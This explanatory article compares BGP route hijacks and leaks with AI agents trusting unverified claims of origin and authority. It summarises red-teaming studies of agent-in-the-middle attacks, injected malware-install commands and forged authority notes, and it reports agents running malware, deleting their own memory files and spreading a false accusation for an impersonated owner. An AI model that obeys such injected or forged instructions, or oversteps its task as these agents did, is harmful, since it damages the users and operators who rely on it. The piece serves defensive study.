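# BGP route hijacks and unverified claims of origin and authority among AI agents

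## How do networks announce routes, and how do AI agents pass on instructions?

The internet's separately run networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Its designers built it to accept what a neighbouring network announces. Since the 1990s, false announcements, some accidental and some deliberate, have diverted traffic to networks that had no right to it. Engineers call such an announcement a route hijack. A similar weakness may exist among AI agents, which are language models that use tools to send messages, run code or make payments. An agent that works with other agents receives claims about where a message came from, who has approved an action and what another agent can do. Often the only evidence for such a claim is the message that contains it.

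### What a network announces

BGP connects autonomous systems (ASes). An AS is a network that follows one routing policy and has a number, such as AS64500. It may belong to an internet provider, a university or a large company. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), which specifies the protocol's current version, stresses that an AS presents other networks with a single coherent routing plan, however many routers and internal arrangements it has.

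An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, written as four numbers from 0 to 255. A prefix is a block of addresses that share their opening bits, and the number of shared bits, called the prefix's length, is written after a slash. An IPv4 prefix of length n holds 2³²⁻ⁿ addresses, so 10.20.0.0/16 covers the 65,536 addresses that begin with 10.20, and 10.20.30.0/24 covers the 256 that begin with 10.20.30.

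Routers in neighbouring networks open a connection and send each other update messages. An update can contain a list of prefixes that the sender no longer offers to reach, a set of attributes that describe a path, and a list of prefixes to which that path leads. Rekhter and colleagues define a route as a set of destinations paired with the attributes of a path to them, and the draft revision by Rekhter, Li and colleagues (2026) keeps that definition.

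The AS path, the list of networks that traffic will supposedly cross, is the route attribute that matters most for hijacks. The network that originates a route enters its own number, and every network that passes the route on to another adds its own number at the front. Suppose AS64500 announces 10.20.0.0/16 to AS64501, which passes it to AS64502. AS64502 receives the path "64501 64500" and passes on "64502 64501 64500". The last number is the origin, the AS that claims the prefix as its own. (BGP's separate ORIGIN field records only how the route entered BGP and names no network.) A router that finds its own network's number in the path normally discards the route to prevent traffic loops.

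This procedure requires no evidence. AS64502 relies on AS64501's claim about the origin and has no record from AS64500 itself. A router might not even check that the path begins with the number of the neighbour that sent it, as Murphy (2006) pointed out in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*. APNIC Labs' *A Survey on Securing Inter-Domain Routing Part 1* attributes this lack of verification to the early internet in which engineers designed BGP, where members trusted one another and saw no need to present credentials.

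### How a router chooses, and why the more specific prefix wins

When several neighbours offer routes to the same prefix, a router has to pick one. It first compares the degree of preference each route has under the local policy in its configuration. The specification leaves that policy to the operator, who usually considers contracts with other networks and their prices. The router compares path lengths only if routes are equally preferred, and it keeps those with the fewest AS numbers. If there is still a tie, it applies a series of finer tests, the last of which picks the route from the neighbour with the lowest address.

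A router announces to its neighbours only the routes that it uses. A false route therefore spreads only through networks that prefer it to the genuine one, each of which adds its own number to the front before passing the route on.

This procedure ranks only routes to the same prefix. A router that accepts a route to a /16 and another to a /24 inside it ordinarily keeps both and chooses between them only when a packet arrives. *Classless Inter-domain Routing (CIDR)* (Fuller and Li, 2006) gives the rule for that choice, called longest match. Of all the prefixes that contain the packet's destination, the router follows the one with the most bits. Path length and the operator's preferences do not affect the choice.

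For example, AS64500 holds 10.20.0.0/16 and announces it, while AS64511 announces 10.20.30.0/24 without any right to these addresses. A packet for 10.20.30.7 matches both prefixes, and routers choose the longer one, so the packet goes to AS64511. This happens in every network that has accepted the /24, even one close to AS64500 and far from AS64511. Traffic for the other 65,280 addresses in the block still goes to AS64500, whose operators may find most of their services working as usual. If AS64511 withdraws its announcement, traffic for 10.20.30.7 follows the /16 again.

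The AS numbers and addresses here are illustrative. *Autonomous System (AS) Number Reservation for Documentation Use* (Huston) lists the numbers 64496 to 64511 as reserved for documentation only. *Address Allocation for Private Internets* (Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) lists addresses that begin with 10 as private, and providers on the real internet should filter out any announcement of them.

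It would be natural to ask why routers do not simply refuse a small block that sits inside somebody else's large one. The trouble is that honest networks make such announcements all the time. In an example that Fuller and Li work through, a customer holds 10.32.0.0/20, a piece of its provider's block, and moves to a second provider without changing its addresses. The second provider announces the /20 while the first goes on announcing 10.32.0.0/13 around it, and longest match takes the customer's traffic to the right place. In form this is identical to what AS64511 did. The difference lies in an agreement between organisations, and a basic update message carries no trace of it. (Engineers later devised a signed record, the Route Origin Authorization or ROA, to supply some of the missing evidence.)

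### How a message reaches an agent

A multi-agent system divides a task among several language models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its Research system as a lead agent that coordinates the work and delegates parts of it to specialised subagents, which run in parallel. The lead agent is generally called an orchestrator. Each agent may have tools, which are ordinary software functions that the model can call to search the web, edit a file or send money. Subagents report back, and the orchestrator combines their reports or forwards what another subagent needs. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that summaries often drop critical details over several such handoffs.

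Agents can also work across company boundaries. In *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey the protocols that would let them do so. One is Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), under which an agent publishes a description of itself called an agent card. They found that most frameworks for building multi-agent systems relied on the platform's own mechanisms, and that authentication often differed between platforms or needed manual configuration. This may be adequate within one company, but it leaves an agent with little to rely on when a message arrives from another company.

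However the agents are arranged, a message reaches a model when software places its text in the model's context, the sequence of text from which the model produces its next output. That sequence also contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the results of tool calls. Labels may separate these parts, but the labels are also in the sequence.

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in its data as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has steered the system without direct access to it, which makes the attack an *indirect* prompt injection.

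SQL injection, a similar-looking confusion in databases, let input from a web form run as a database command. Engineers cured it with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from interpreting the input as a command, whatever it contains. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a cure. A database handles commands and data by different means, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can train models to give some instructions priority, or mark untrusted passages. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

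Suppose a company has an accounts agent with a payment tool. A procurement agent tells it that the finance director has approved a $10,000 payment to a supplier. The message reads the same whether the procurement agent got the approval from the director, inferred it from a friendly email, copied it from an invoice on which a fraudster had typed it, or made a mistake. If the accounts agent pays, it does roughly what a router does when it sends a packet to AS64511. Both act on a claim that came through the regular channel in the regular form.

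A message falsely saying that the director has approved a payment can deceive an accounts agent without prompt injection. An agent instructed to pay whatever the director approves could follow its instructions exactly and still send the money to a thief, because it lacks evidence about whether the approval is real. The problem is different if the message adds that today's payments are exempt from the usual check and the agent then skips it. The message has then changed the agent's procedure, and better evidence about the director would not by itself prevent that.

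Routers read fixed fields and models read prose, which affects every comparison between the two systems. The bits in a prefix field can only denote a prefix, and the router treats a message that does not fit the format as an error. A false announcement can lead a router to select the route it advertises, but unless the software has a flaw, it cannot rewrite the rules by which the router chooses or switch off a filter. Routing is the easier problem in this respect, because prose that makes a claim to a model can also contain instructions for how to treat that claim.

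### Four separate questions

Murphy traced the risks in BGP to three gaps. The protocol had no strong built-in protection for the integrity of messages and the identity of the neighbour sending them, no way to validate an AS's authority to announce a prefix, and no way to ensure that the path attributes were authentic. Splitting the first gap in two and broadening the last from the path to the whole claim gives four questions that apply to the payment as well as the route.

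| Question | Routing example | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking? | Does the update come from the neighbour at the other end of the connection? | Does the message come from the procurement agent? |
| Did anyone alter the message? | Are the prefix and path the ones that the neighbour sent? | Did the procurement agent write $10,000, or $1,000? |
| May the speaker decide this? | Does AS64511 have the right to originate 10.20.30.0/24? | May the procurement agent release money, or vouch for the director? |
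| Is the claim true? | Will packets on this path reach the real 10.20.30.7? | Did the director approve this payment? |

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is speaking, from authorization, which establishes what that speaker may decide. The two are easily confused. The BGP specification requires routers to support a protection based on a secret that two neighbours share in advance, which makes it hard for an outsider to insert or change messages between them. As Murphy observed, this does not protect against bogus information from a legitimate neighbour. AS64511's claim to the /24 is still false even if it proves its identity on every message it sends. Similarly, a procurement agent with valid credentials can pass on an approval that nobody gave.

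Whether a sender has the authority to make a claim is also separate from whether the claim is true. Fuller and Li consider a network that announces a whole block after losing its internal connection to one part of it. The network has every right to make the announcement, but packets for the missing part are not delivered. Murphy mentions that a network that falsely claims a prefix may forward the packets to the rightful holder, so they still arrive after a detour through a network with no right to carry them. In the payment example, the director may have given a genuine approval based on a forged invoice. Or the procurement agent may report the approval correctly although nobody gave it the job of reporting approvals. The agent then lacks standing, which is an entitlement to make claims on the subject, whether or not they are true. A credential can certify standing, but it cannot establish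 that the supplier did the work.

Most messages reach the recipient through someone other than their source, so identifying who delivered a message does not identify where it originated. AS64501 announces to AS64502 a prefix that AS64500 originated, and the procurement agent tells the accounts agent about a decision by the finance director.

### An earlier comparison between BGP and language models

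*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman et al., January 2025) looks to computer security for lessons about the safety training of language models. It uses BGP mainly as a parallel for reward hacking, in which a system achieves a high score by means its designers did not intend. In the paper's account, network operators jointly compute the shortest routes, and an operator with its own aims can divert traffic by announcing false routes that look ideal. The paper's AI example is a test of OpenAI's o1-preview model in a hacking exercise. The target failed to start, so the model scanned the network, found the service that managed the test environment, and used it to start the target. The paper recommends some form of verification for both routing and models.

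In that comparison the model corresponds to the dishonest network, whereas the accounts agent corresponds to the router, which has to decide whether to act on a claim it receives, so it needs a different remedy. Verification against reward hacking tests what the model has produced, but the accounts agent needs evidence about a message somebody else produced, even if its own training had left it with no tendency to cheat. The description of BGP in the paper's appendix is also too simple here, because it says the shortest route wins, while AS64511 captures the traffic for 10.20.30.7 however long its path is.

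Williams-King and colleagues draw another parallel in the same paper that is closer to the payment example. They observe that BGP and safety fine-tuning both add security to a system designed without it, and that this tends to leave gaps. They note that rebuilding the internet's architecture would now be very expensive, and that the alternative is to put a secure layer on top of the insecure one.

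## What happened when networks believed every route announcement?

Operators can protect themselves with a filter, a list of the routes their routers will accept from a particular neighbour. BGP does not require one, and several of the best-known routing failures began at a connection that lacked a suitable filter.

### AS7007, 1997

On 25 April 1997 the American internet provider MAI Network Services received about 23,000 routes from a smaller provider that was its customer. In *7007 Explanation and Apology* (Bono, 1997), MAI's director of network services admitted that the company had no proper filter on that connection. Its router rejected routes that contained MAI's own AS numbers, but these routes did not contain any.

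The router, which used the number AS7007, then malfunctioned in a way that Bono could not explain. It split the routes into smaller blocks, bringing the total to more than 73,000, and deleted their AS paths. When it announced the routes to Sprint, a large American backbone network, each path contained only AS7007, so a small provider's router appeared to be the origin of much of the internet.

The routes won by longest match because they covered smaller blocks. A report in RISKS Digest (1997) said they reached Sprint "designated as optimal", but BGP has no such designation. Another provider, Net Access, lost contact with the outside world at 11:30 a.m., according to Freedman (1997) in *7007*. His engineers kept resetting their connections to get rid of the routes, but the routes kept coming back because Sprint, UUNET and MCI all had them. Traffic that reached AS7007 overwhelmed its equipment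 and went no further, according to Madory (2023) in *A Brief History of the Internet’s Biggest BGP Incidents*.

The diversion continued even after MAI withdrew the false routes, which should have ended it. MAI closed its connection to Sprint at 11:45 a.m., restarted the router at noon and unplugged everything at 12:15. Ten minutes later, when the router had no power, Sprint called to warn that it was about to cut the line because it could still see the routes. Sprint's technicians still could not clear them at 2:14 p.m., and some of the routes remained on the west coast until about 7 p.m.

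According to the report in RISKS Digest, some providers lost contact with most of the US backbone for up to three hours. That day, Corbato (1997), a network engineer at the University of Washington, asked why the network next to AS7007 had not filtered AS7007's routes. MAI's mistake would have stayed local if Sprint had filtered them. After the incident, MAI filtered the routes from all its neighbours.

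### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, 2008

In February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered a block on YouTube because of a video it considered anti-Islamic. YouTube was announcing 208.65.152.0/22, a range of 1,024 addresses. To carry out the order, Pakistan Telecom announced a quarter of that range, 208.65.153.0/24, so that it could attract the country's YouTube traffic and discard it.

The announcement was meant for networks inside Pakistan, but Pakistan Telecom also sent it to PCCW Global, one of the companies that connected Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the world, and PCCW forwarded it. RIPE NCC, Europe's internet address registry, documents this from its routing records in *YouTube Hijacking*. PCCW had not checked whether its customer was entitled to the prefix. CircleID's analysis describes BGP as relying on "a transitive trust model", in which a network that accepts a neighbour's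 route also accepts whatever that neighbour failed to check.

YouTube became unreachable from most, and perhaps all, of the internet, according to *RIPE NCC publishes case study of youtube.com hijack* (Karrenberg, 2008). In the timeline in *YouTube Prefix Hijacking* (Refice), the outage began at 18:47 UTC on 24 February and service was back to normal at 21:03.

YouTube's engineers had no control over Pakistan Telecom's routers or PCCW's, so they competed for the traffic. At 20:07 they announced the same /24 themselves. The two routes were now equally specific, so this would bring back traffic only from networks that preferred YouTube's. YouTube also announced /25 prefixes, half the size of the false block, and these won wherever networks accepted them. (Net Access had resorted to something similar in 1997, when it announced smaller blocks to restore some customers' connections.)

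The other remedy was to phone PCCW. According to Lockhart's *YouTube IP Hijacking* (2008), PCCW received several calls, including some from YouTube, before it moved to shut down its links to Pakistan Telecom. It withdrew the route just before 21:00. Other governments' blocks have since spread beyond their borders in the same way. Madory mentions that telecoms companies in Myanmar in 2021 and Russia in 2022 affected users abroad when they tried to block Twitter at home.

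### Amazon's DNS addresses, 2018

The people who diverted Amazon's traffic on 24 April 2018 wanted to steal cryptocurrency from users of a website called MyEtherWallet. They targeted the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name such as myetherwallet.com into the address of a server. MyEtherWallet used Amazon's DNS service, Route 53, so anyone who could impersonate Amazon's DNS servers could send the website's visitors to a server of their choice without needing the website's own addresses.

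Amazon announced the relevant addresses in /23 blocks of 512. Siddiqui reported for the Internet Society that a monitoring service recorded the first false route, for a /24 block inside one of these, at 11:05 UTC. It came from eNet, an internet provider in Columbus, Ohio. According to the monitoring company ThousandEyes, eNet could reach many other providers through its connections at two major exchange points, and two of those providers spread the false routes across the internet. One was Hurricane Electric, a large carrier.

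Traffic for Amazon's DNS servers now reached a false server, which answered only queries about MyEtherWallet. Many people looked up the site's address through an intermediary that had no part in the attack. Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS service, found that the diversion had affected its servers in eleven cities, including Chicago and Sydney. Those servers sent queries meant for Amazon to the false server, so anyone who relied on them could get the false answer even if their own network had not accepted the false route. Route 53 customers with no connection to cryptocurrency were also affected, because the false server did not answer queries about their sites.

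TLS, the encryption behind secure web pages, was the one MyEtherWallet defence that worked as designed. It requires a site to present a certificate of its identity, and the thieves had no valid one, so browsers showed a warning. Madory writes that many visitors clicked past the warning and some then entered their login details.

The diversion lasted about two hours and covered up to 1,280 addresses. TechTarget's *BGP routing security flaw caused Amazon Route 53 incident*, published the same week, put the loss at about $150,000, while Madory gives $17 million.

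### Route leaks

AS7007, Pakistan Telecom and eNet each appeared as the origin of addresses that belonged to someone else. A route leak can do similar damage even when the origin is correct. RFC 7908, a 2016 document from the internet's main standards body, defines a leak as the spread of an announcement beyond its intended scope. That scope depends largely on which networks pay others to carry their traffic.

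A customer pays a provider to connect it to the whole internet. Two networks may also agree to be peers and exchange traffic for their own customers, usually without payment. A network normally announces its customers' routes to everyone, because those customers pay it to carry their traffic, but it announces routes learned from a peer or a provider only to its customers. If it passed a peer's routes to a provider, it would be offering to carry traffic between the two at its own expense, possibly over links that are far too small.

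MainOne, a large Nigerian telecommunications company, broke this rule in November 2018, when a configuration error caused it to announce to its providers the routes it had learned from its peers. Those peers included major content delivery networks, which keep copies of popular web content close to users. China Telecom, one of the providers, failed to filter the routes and passed them on to its own customers and peers. A significant share of the affected networks' traffic then travelled through China, where someone could have intercepted it.

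Suppose that AS64500 is one of the content networks, AS64501 is in MainOne's position and AS64502 is the provider. The provider's neighbours receive the path "64502 64501 64500". The path is accurate, since AS64500 holds the prefix and announced it to AS64501, which is connected to AS64502. Packets that follow it may arrive, if the links can bear the load. But AS64501 broke an agreement, which the update does not show, by passing the route to AS64502. A router that checked only the origin would therefore have accepted the route, however good its information about who held the prefix.

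In the leak of June 2019, Allegheny Technologies, an American company that bought its connection from two providers, DQE Communications and Verizon, passed thousands of DQE's routes to Verizon. DQE used a route optimiser, software that can split prefixes into smaller ones to steer traffic within a network. Once Verizon had passed those smaller prefixes on, routers across the internet followed the longest match and sent traffic towards Allegheny, causing a severe disruption. The origins in the paths were still correct, but some of the prefixes were fragments that the optimiser had created. Madory points out that Verizon could have caught some of these fragments. Cloudflare, for example, had published a maximum length for its prefixes in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the certificate system for address blocks, and the fragments exceeded it.

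A leak can go on for much longer if it doesn't overload anything. According to Madory, China Telecom leaked routes to Verizon's Asia-Pacific network for more than two years, which sent some of the world's traffic to that network through mainland China.

### Bitcoin miners, November 2026

Bitcoin miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and a correct guess earns new bitcoin. Most miners join a pool, which hands out work and shares the rewards. Their machines commonly communicate with the pool through Stratum V1, a protocol from 2012. It sends everything unencrypted and gives a machine no way to check that the server it connects to belongs to the pool.

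In early November 2026 miners began to report strange settings. Logs from three machines in Brazil showed the connection dropping, the machine reconnecting to the same name and the same address, and the difficulty of the assigned work then climbing to 536,870,912. The pool operator Braiins searched 30 days of its records and found that it had never sent any miner a value so high. Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT*, published on 25 November, gives these figures for the diversions it then identified:

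| Date | Main location | Episodes | Size of each episode | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–12 November | Brazil and Argentina | 19 | 120–400 mining sites, 36–174 PH/s | 1.5 minutes to 3 hours |
| 16 November | Brazil | 1, recorded packet by packet | 3 miners in the recording | 3 minutes |
| 20 November | Europe | 4 | 1,050–1,600 mining sites, 600–1,900 PH/s | 6 to 49 minutes |

One PH/s is a thousand trillion guesses per second. At its peak, the diverted power accounted for about one in every 550 guesses by Bitcoin miners, according to EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026).

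Antipov (2026) reports in *Биткоин-майнеров обокрали, даже не взламывая их оборудование* that in one episode the genuine route covered 4,096 addresses and the false one covered 256 of them, including the mining pool's server. The attacker also listed the rightful holder as the origin in the path, so monitoring systems that checked only the origin raised no alarm. Thieves had used the same forgery in 2022 against Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service, and attackers used it again in 2026 to deliver malicious updates for Softaculous's Virtualizor software, according to Risky Bulletin's *BGP hijack targets Virtualizor to deliver malicious updates* (2026). Some internet providers used RPKI checks to reject the false mining routes, but many providers do not make such checks.

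The attack also relied on Stratum V1. The impostor accepted any username and password that a miner sent, according to CoinLab's *Braiins* (2026). It then gave the miner genuine work from another large pool and submitted the results under the attacker's account. The machines ran at full power and showed a live connection. The only obvious symptom was on the real pool's dashboard, where the miner's contribution had fallen to zero.

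Checking either the route or the pool's identity would have protected a miner. If a miner's provider rejected the false route, the miner stayed connected to the real pool, whatever protocol it used. A miner using Stratum V2, which authenticates the pool, could have been diverted but would not have worked for the impostor. Stratum V1 over TLS gives the same protection only if the machine checks the certificate. Antipov reports that Braiins tested seven versions of mining software and found that two widely used ones accepted invalid certificates.

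The theft seems to have been small. EconoTimes says the diverted rewards stayed below $17,000, although Antipov writes that Braiins disclosed no loss. The published figures make the low number plausible. Miners together earn about 450 new bitcoin a day. If every episode in the table had run for the longest time and at the highest power in its group, the attacker would have collected about 0.29 bitcoin, or roughly $17,000 at $60,000 per bitcoin. An attacker who used the same method in 2014 took about $83,000. According to Sophos, the victims in that case also kept receiving work but stopped receiving rewards.

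On the evening of 20 November a provider blocked the network that was spreading the false route. Two days later Braiins still saw similar announcements for address blocks that contain other large pools' servers. Those blocks also host thousands of unrelated services, so the announcements do not prove that the pools were the target.

### Honest relays, and the share of attacks

The damage in these cases depended on networks that had no part in the original error or attack. Sprint, PCCW, Hurricane Electric, China Telecom and Verizon received correctly formed routes, used them and passed them on, which is how BGP is meant to work. A provider is best placed to check a customer's announcement because it has a contract with that customer and can ask which addresses the customer holds. A network three steps away has no such contract and receives the route from a large, reputable neighbour, so a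 false route looks as well supported as a genuine one.

The victims also could not have prevented the diversions by running their own networks more carefully. YouTube's announcement was correct throughout the two hours its site was unreachable. Net Access was not a customer of MAI and had done no business with the MAI customer whose routes started the trouble. The miners were using an insecure protocol, but the holder of the pool's addresses had announced them properly and never saw the diverted connections.

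There is no reliable figure for how many incidents are errors and how many are attacks. An update does not record why somebody sent it, and Madory warns that attackers may disguise their work as an accident. Pakistan Telecom deliberately announced its route within Pakistan, but the announcement spread abroad by mistake. Qrator's *BGP hijacks* reports that two days after the Amazon theft, a network that had been invisible since its registration almost two years earlier announced sixteen /8 blocks, a sixteenth of all IPv4 addresses, and other networks accepted them. The paper's full title includes the question of whether such events are malicious or mistakes.

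The security company Curator recorded eleven global route leaks and one global hijack in the third quarter of 2026, according to CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026). These categories don't establish intent, but leaks are often accidental, so error probably caused most of the widest disruptions that quarter. Small, targeted diversions such as those of the miners may never appear in a global count. Curator also found that the number of networks committing hijacks of any size had fallen by 38.2% in a year, which it attributes to the spread of signed RPKI records.

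## Do AI agents believe false claims about who is speaking?

PCCW accepted Pakistan Telecom's false route because it came from a known customer in the usual format. AI agents often accept false messages from one another for similar reasons. In experiments, how often they do so ranges from almost never to almost always, depending on the model and how the message arrives.

### Altered messages

He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested what they call an agent-in-the-middle attack in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*. The attacker controlled the messages sent to one agent in a team, but could not change the agents themselves or the messages between the others. A hostile language model read messages on their way to the victim and wrote the victim an instruction that served the attacker's goal. It then judged from later messages how well the instruction had worked, and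 revised it. The victim's replies spread the effect to the rest of the team.

Most of the tests used GPT-4o agents in two common frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. The teams answered multiple-choice science questions or wrote short programs. In some tests the attacker wanted the team to refuse to help. In others the aim was to plant a specific fault, either an answer shifted by four letters, so that A became E, or an extra function that scanned the names of the user's files. These are the success rates for planting a fault in AutoGen teams:

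| How the agents were connected | Biology questions | Programming tasks (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| In a chain | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| In a tree, with children reporting to parents | 40.7% | 90.4% |
| Each to all the others | 43.9% | 96.3% |
| At random | 51.5% | 82.6% |

He and colleagues suggest that the other agents accepted the extra function more readily because the program still worked, whereas a changed answer was easier to notice. In a chain, the agents after the victim had no other account to compare with the victim's.

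The victim's position also mattered. In the fully connected team, whose agents spoke in a fixed order, attacking the third agent instead of the second raised the rate on biology questions from 43.9% to 95.3%. The attacker's tone mattered too. The 43.9% came from an attacker that claimed expertise and refused to negotiate, while a milder version reached 13.6%. The attack worked better when the attacker used a stronger model and worse when the team did.

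He and colleagues also attacked two systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, which passes work down a line of agents without monitoring, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time, whichever agent was targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but succeeded in 45% to 69% of attempts through the chief technology officer and the programmer. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, which gave the attacker fewer opportunities to interfere in the early phases.

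GPT-4o is now an old model, but in *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack from its published description and ran it on two newer models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a defence, AutoGen teams of every structure failed on all the programming tasks. Camel teams failed on 1.4% to 89.8% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the team's structure. MetaGPT, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed on 90% of one set of programming tasks and all of another. Lun and colleagues treat these rates as indicative only, because they depend on how faithfully the researchers rebuilt the attack. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so the newest models may do better.

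The victims in both studies could not check whether a message had been altered in transit, so the rates measure how readily a team acts on altered content it cannot verify. The attacker also needs a position on the message's path, such as control of a third-party gateway that decrypts messages to forward them. Cryptography can expose such tampering, but not a false claim made by the genuine sender.

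### The same request from a user, a document and a fellow agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried three ways of getting agents to install malware. In the first, a user typed the request. In the second, the request was hidden in a document that the agent read while answering an innocent question. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which could use the computer's command line. The tests covered 18 models current in July 2025, with six versions of the request and up to three attempts at each. A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once.

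| Source of the request | Vulnerable models | Approximate share of model-and-version pairs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | 74% |
| Document | 15 of 18 | 58% |
| Fellow agent | 18 of 18 | 81% |

The last column comes from adding up the study's detailed results. The gap was widest for some of the more cautious models. Claude 4 Sonnet ran the malware for one of the six versions when a user typed it and for four when another agent sent it.

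Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat fellow agents as inherently trustworthy. The experiment does not quite establish this, because it changed more than the sender. When the command came from the user or a document, suspicious text surrounded it, such as an order to ignore everything the model knew, while the second agent received only the command. The second agent's standing instructions also said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, so obeying those agents was arguably its job.

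A further test on three of the models replaced the command line with a tool for testing network connections, and the order reversed. The attack still worked when it came from a user or a document, but failed through a fellow agent, because the second agent took only the network address from the message and ignored the rest. The attack worked again with a more flexible tool that could search for files and run commands on them.

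*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) compared how models treat identical text from different senders. A model answered a question about a short fictional passage, then received a report that argued for the wrong answer. Models adopted the wrong answer in 102 of 120 trials when the report came from their own subagent, and in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a peer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected the peer's message every time but still accepted the same content from a subagent. These two models seem to trust agents they have sent to do a job, rather than fellow agents in general.

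Wang and Mannby then tested two widely used coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They placed a forged note among genuine files. The note bore a senior archivist's signature and title and claimed that an earlier record had been misread. Claude Opus 5 accepted the note in 1 of 180 trials when it read the files itself, and in 20 when it relied on a weaker subagent, Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex the figures were 0 and 44. When the subagent was as strong as the orchestrator, the note was accepted in 0 trials in Claude Code and 1 in Codex, so the weaker subagent accounts for most of the errors. Its summaries could leave out the signs of forgery. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) similarly reports that handoffs between agents keep a claim of authorisation but drop the fact that it was unverified.

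The strong models' success in this test depended on two flaws that the researchers deliberately put in the forgeries. The forgeries were older than the records they supposedly corrected, and they lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. Wang and Mannby then removed both flaws from another forgery, a notice of correction, which left even a careful reader little sign that it was forged. The strong models accepted it in 175 of 180 trials in Claude Code and in all 180 in Codex, with no subagent involved.

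### Claims of rank

A false message is often more persuasive when its sender is given a title such as "expert". In another of Wang and Mannby's experiments, each of 13 models answered a question correctly from a passage. The researchers then withheld the passage while another agent, described as either a peer or an expert, argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how many times out of 180 some of the models switched to the wrong answer.

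| Model | No message | Peer | Claimed expert | Claimed expert, passage still visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 | 78 | 176 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 133 | 168 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 82 | 118 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The claim of expertise clearly raised the error rate in nine of the 13 models. Keeping the passage in view protected all of them except GPT-3.5-turbo.

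Across 18 models, Wang and Mannby found that those least swayed by a peer's bare assertion tended to be the most swayed by forged evidence. The assertion never swayed Claude Sonnet 5, but the forged document always did. This may be because a model trained to follow evidence over social pressure will also follow forged evidence.

Plainer labels seem to matter less. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes a test that gave models the same wrong draft with different descriptions of its source. GPT-4o-mini abandoned a correct answer 26.6% of the time when the draft came from "a teammate", 25.0% when it came from "an unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no label. Two newer models made fewer errors, but the label again made little difference. With only 64 to 70 questions per model, the test could have missed a small effect. Even so, it suggests that much of the harm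 comes from a message's content, regardless of its stated source.

In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), agents without approval made unauthorised requests in all 60 cases when a message claimed authority, and in all 60 when it did not. Because the rate was already 100% without the claim, the test cannot show whether claiming authority makes such requests more likely.

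Other models resist fabricated authority almost completely. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested models against an attacker that invented authority in a paper-reviewing task, for example by putting a forged change to a reviewer's score in the author's reply. The attack succeeded in 47 of 60 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, one against GPT-5.4 and none against Claude Opus 4.6. However, Opus was the worst of the three at protecting a secret, so its good result here is weak evidence of its general security. According to *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026), an instruction about provenance can reduce this kind of failure.

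### Impersonating an agent's owner

Evidence from live agents is thinner. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to mislead a group of agents that had real email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines. The attacks were staged in a laboratory, and case studies cannot show how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

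One agent, Ash, had an owner called Chris. A researcher whom Ash had already refused changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again. Discord gives each account a permanent ID, and Ash noticed that the researcher's ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the display name as proof that the researcher was Chris. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and configuration, and the researcher was able to reassign administrative access.

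Another researcher later used the same disguise to report a fake emergency to Ash, claiming that a named person was trying to harm Chris and others. Ash sent the accusation to its whole mailing list, and several recipients were asking about it within minutes. Ash also tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but a temporary suspension prevented this.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions so the agent can check it in every channel. This would help on Discord, but an agent that works across several services may not have a stable ID to check.

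Two other agents, Doug and Mira, did better. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both rightly refused to cooperate. They then sought confirmation from Andy's Discord account, but this check was worthless because an impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. In another test, an agent dismissed a series of fake administrator commands, saying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority".

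Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the model may explain part of the difference. Several researchers had also failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. In other cases, impersonation was unnecessary because agents carried out harmless-looking file commands for whoever asked.

### Why a forged label can work

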